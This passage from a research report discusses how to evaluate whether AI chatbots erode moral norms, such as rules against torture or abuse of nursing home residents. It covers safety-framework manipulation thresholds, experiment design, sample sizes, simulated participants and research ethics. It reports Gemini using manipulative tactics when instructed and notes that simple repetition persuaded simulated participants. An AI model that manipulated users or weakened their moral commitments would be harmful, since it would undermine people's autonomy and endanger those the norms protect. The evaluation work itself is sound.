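Participants in India responded differently from those in the UK and the US on nearly every measure, so a reassuring result in one country may not hold in another. Akbulut and colleagues took their measurements straight after the conversations, and nobody had to give up a moral rule. Still, a test of norm erosion would benefit from counting the people who switch sides and giving them a chance to act on their new view.

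### What would trigger action

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this threshold if someone could misuse the model to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe, large-scale harm. Google DeepMind (2026) presents the manipulation study as part of its work on this threshold.

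If test results or expert judgment set off an alert before a model reaches the threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is and draws up a response plan. If the model reaches the threshold, staff must develop safeguards and write a *safety case*, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company releases the model to the public only after approving that argument in an internal review.

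Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory, and its definition gives no figure for a "substantial" change. A reader therefore can't tell from the definition whether the model crossed the threshold when 49% of people switched sides on a policy, compared with 31% after reading cards.

OpenAI's first framework also had a threshold for persuasion. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that its highest level was content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped the category, so a high score on a persuasion test does not trigger the framework's safeguards. OpenAI now handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

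OpenAI says persuasion does not meet its definition of severe harm, but thezvi finds this argument entirely unpersuasive. Fortune (2025) also reported criticism of the removal of persuasion from the Preparedness Framework. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU, and said the framework was still the foundation of its approach.

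According to Akbulut and colleagues, the EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, and the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. These definitions fit norm erosion poorly, because a weakened norm may hurt nobody until years later, when someone has a reason to break it. Measuring the norm directly could give an earlier warning.

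### What a test of norm erosion needs

Researchers should choose the norms before they collect data. Suitable norms include those against torturing prisoners, hitting nursing home residents and falsifying election results. If they instead test 20 norms at the 5% significance level and report whichever one moved, they have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰, if the tests are independent).

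If nearly everyone rates torture at the extreme end of a wrongness scale, researchers will learn little from the ratings about how firmly people hold the rule against it. They could also ask whether any benefit would make torture acceptable and, if so, how large it would have to be.

The model should argue against the norm with one randomly chosen group and for it with another. A third group should discuss the norm with a model that takes no side, and a fourth should talk about something unrelated. If the first three groups all become less firm about the norm, treating it as open to debate may itself weaken it.

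Another group should hear the case against the norm from skilled human persuaders. If they weaken the norm as much as the model does, AI adds to the danger mainly by making such persuasion cheap and widely available. If the model does much better, people may face a kind of pressure against the norm that they have not faced before. The human persuaders and the model should each argue at their normal speed, because speed and length explain much of AI's advantage in political arguments.

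At the follow-up, participants should judge cases nobody has discussed with them. If someone who heard an argument for torturing a bomber now also accepts torturing a kidnapper, her rule against torture has probably weakened. Process dissociation could help show whether she has come to care less about the harm or more about the benefits.

Conduct is harder to test, because researchers cannot let participants hurt anyone. They could instead measure whether participants enforce the norm, for example by reporting a simulated case of abuse or giving up part of a bonus to punish an abuser. These acts are imperfect substitutes, since a carer might stop reporting colleagues but never hit a resident. But a fall in reporting would weaken the norm's enforcement even if no more people broke the rule.

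Finally, some participants should use the model for months as an ordinary assistant. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, each of 770 Italians had four conversations, a week apart, with the same model on the same topic, such as climate change. After each conversation, they rated their conviction and made a hypothetical donation. The researchers assigned the topic, whereas the hidden chatbot in Kalla's eight-week experiment waited for the subject to come up. A test of norm erosion could use Kalla's approach over a longer period.

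### Why averages mislead

It can be dangerous for a few people to abandon a norm, even if average commitment to it hardly changes. Suppose 1,000 carers rate how firmly they would refuse to hit a resident, from 0 to 100, and all start at 95. One chatbot makes everyone slightly less firm, while another persuades 20 people to abandon the rule and has no effect on the rest.

| Chatbot | What changes | Average afterwards | Carers who drop the rule |
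|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everyone falls from 95 to 92 | 92.0 | 0 |
| B | 20 fall from 95 to 0 | 93.1 | 20 |

Chatbot A has the larger average effect, but chatbot B is far more dangerous to residents, so an evaluation that reported only averages would rank them wrongly. Researchers should therefore make the share of people who abandon the rule their main result, and define "abandon" in advance.

Real conversations can produce similarly uneven effects. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) recorded people's opinions after every message from GPT-5. They sorted 84 participants into two groups by how their opinions had changed. One group of 44 moved by about 4 points out of 100 on average, and the other 40 moved by about 44 points. The overall average of about 23 points describes neither group well.

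The division may be less sharp than it looks, because a sorting method can split a continuous range into two groups. The topics were ordinary debate questions, such as whether social media makes people stupid, so it is unknown whether a prohibition on serious harm would produce the same pattern.

### How many people a test needs

To plan an experiment, researchers choose its *power*, the chance of detecting an effect that really exists. With 80% power and the usual 5% significance level, comparing the averages of two equal groups requires:

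people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The required number of people grows quickly as the effect shrinks, because *d* is squared. A test would need about 121 people per group to detect the 0.36 effect of Kalla's single open conversation, and about 13,600 per group to detect the 0.034 effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion.

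Adjusting for ratings taken before the conversation can reduce these numbers. If first and later ratings have a correlation of *r*, the adjustment multiplies the required sample by 1 − *r*². With the average correlation of 0.66 that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found for sacrificial dilemmas, the numbers fall to about 68 and 7,700. The reduction would be smaller after several months if people's ratings became less correlated with their first ones.

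To compare the shares of people who abandon a norm, *p*₁ in one group and *p*₂ in the other, researchers need a different formula:

people per group ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 7.85 in the formula is (1.96 + 0.84)², calculated from the unrounded values. For a rise from 1% to 3%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0291) / 0.0004, or about 770. The table gives approximate numbers for other changes.

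| Share who abandon the norm | People per group |
|---|---|
| Rises from 1% to 3% | 770 |
| Rises from 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| Rises from 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 |

An experiment with five groups would therefore need about 11,500 people to detect a rise from 1% to 2% between any two of them, and more if researchers made many comparisons. Researchers would also have to allow for dropout. In the Italian study, 814 of the 2,545 people invited completed all four conversations. At that rate, researchers would have to invite about 7,200 people per group to end with 2,300.

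Careless answers also make rare outcomes harder to measure. If 2% of participants choose at random between "acceptable" and "unacceptable", about 1% of every group will appear to accept torture only because of careless answers. Detecting a true rise from 1% to 3% would then take nearly 1,200 people per group instead of 770. Asking the question twice in different words would help to identify careless participants.

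### Simulated participants

Language models could simulate the participants instead, which would be cheap and wouldn't make any real person more willing to hurt someone. But the models' answers may not change for the same reasons that real people change their minds.

Moore and colleagues tested a persuader that only repeated that a statement was true or false. They tried it on two kinds of simulated participant, both language models playing a role. It ranked first of six persuaders with one kind and second with the other, ahead of most leading models. In one case, it raised a simulated participant's agreement that governments should be able to censor the internet from 3% to 92%, while GPT-5's arguments had barely changed that participant's view.

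They then built a simulated participant that tracked several related beliefs and adjusted them in response to each claim. The repetitive persuader now came last. A language model rated this version 81 out of 100 for how humanlike it was, compared with 80 for real participants and about 65 for the simpler simulations. But it was only very slightly better at predicting how particular people's beliefs would change, so humanlike conversation is not enough to make a simulation accurate.

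Measured persuasion rates can depend on which simulated people are used and which model plays them. In *A Thousand Faces*, Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou (2026) created 1,000 simulated people with detailed life histories and reasons for their views. When the model DeepSeek played them, a simple persuader succeeded 20% of the time. The same persuader succeeded between 78% and 99% of the time on three older sets of simulated people, though those sets used different definitions of success, which may explain part of the gap. When another model, Qwen, played the new set and judged the outcomes, success fell from 20% to 5%. The ranking of three persuasion strategies stayed the same whichever model played the new set, so simulations may be more useful for comparing strategies than for estimating how many people would give way.

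Simulated people can also distort the persuader's behaviour. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, Gemini used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of its replies when told to manipulate simulated people, about twice its rate with real people.

Protective norms are also hard to test with simulations. A model playing a carer may refuse to accept violence because its developer trained it to, so its refusal is not evidence of how carers would respond. Researchers could still use simulations to find out whether a model will argue against a norm at all, and which arguments it uses, before showing those arguments to people. But simulations cannot measure what share of real people would abandon the norm.

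### The ethics of weakening a norm

An experiment that weakened a protective norm would harm its participants and perhaps other people. If the share who would accept abuse rose from 1% to 2% in a group of 2,300, about 23 people would have given up the norm against it because of the research.

Akbulut and colleagues avoided serious harm by using invented supplements, investment funds and charities, and an ethics committee supervised the study. Afterwards, participants watched a video, read an explanation and had to take a quiz on it. This *debriefing* corrected false impressions that the study had created, such as the belief that the charities existed.

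Debriefing is less reliable for moral arguments than for conspiracy theories. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, telling people that a conspiracy theory rested on false claims more than reversed the chatbot's effect on their beliefs. But an argument for torture may contain no false claims to correct, so someone who found it convincing may stay convinced after learning that researchers had instructed the chatbot to make it.

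To find out whether an effect lasts, researchers have to leave it uncorrected until the follow-up, and participants may act on their weakened norm during those weeks. Telling people in advance that a chatbot will try to weaken their moral views would be more honest, but warnings can roughly halve AI's persuasive effect, so the test would probably understate the risk to people who get no warning.

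Researchers could start with rules whose failure does little damage, such as returning extra change to a shop. They could weaken participants' commitment to such a rule in one conversation, then check whether a second conversation restores it, including on new cases. They would have a case for testing a more serious norm only if this worked reliably. Even then, the first participants should not be people who work with prisoners or nursing home residents. The researchers should also check results in small batches and stop if anyone abandons the norm and does not return to it.

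For the gravest rules, such as the one against shooting unarmed civilians, even this seems hard to justify. Researchers could instead ask large samples the same questions every year and record how people use AI. These surveys could detect a decline in support for the rules without anyone trying to cause one. They could not prove that AI was responsible, because heavy users differ from other people in many ways.
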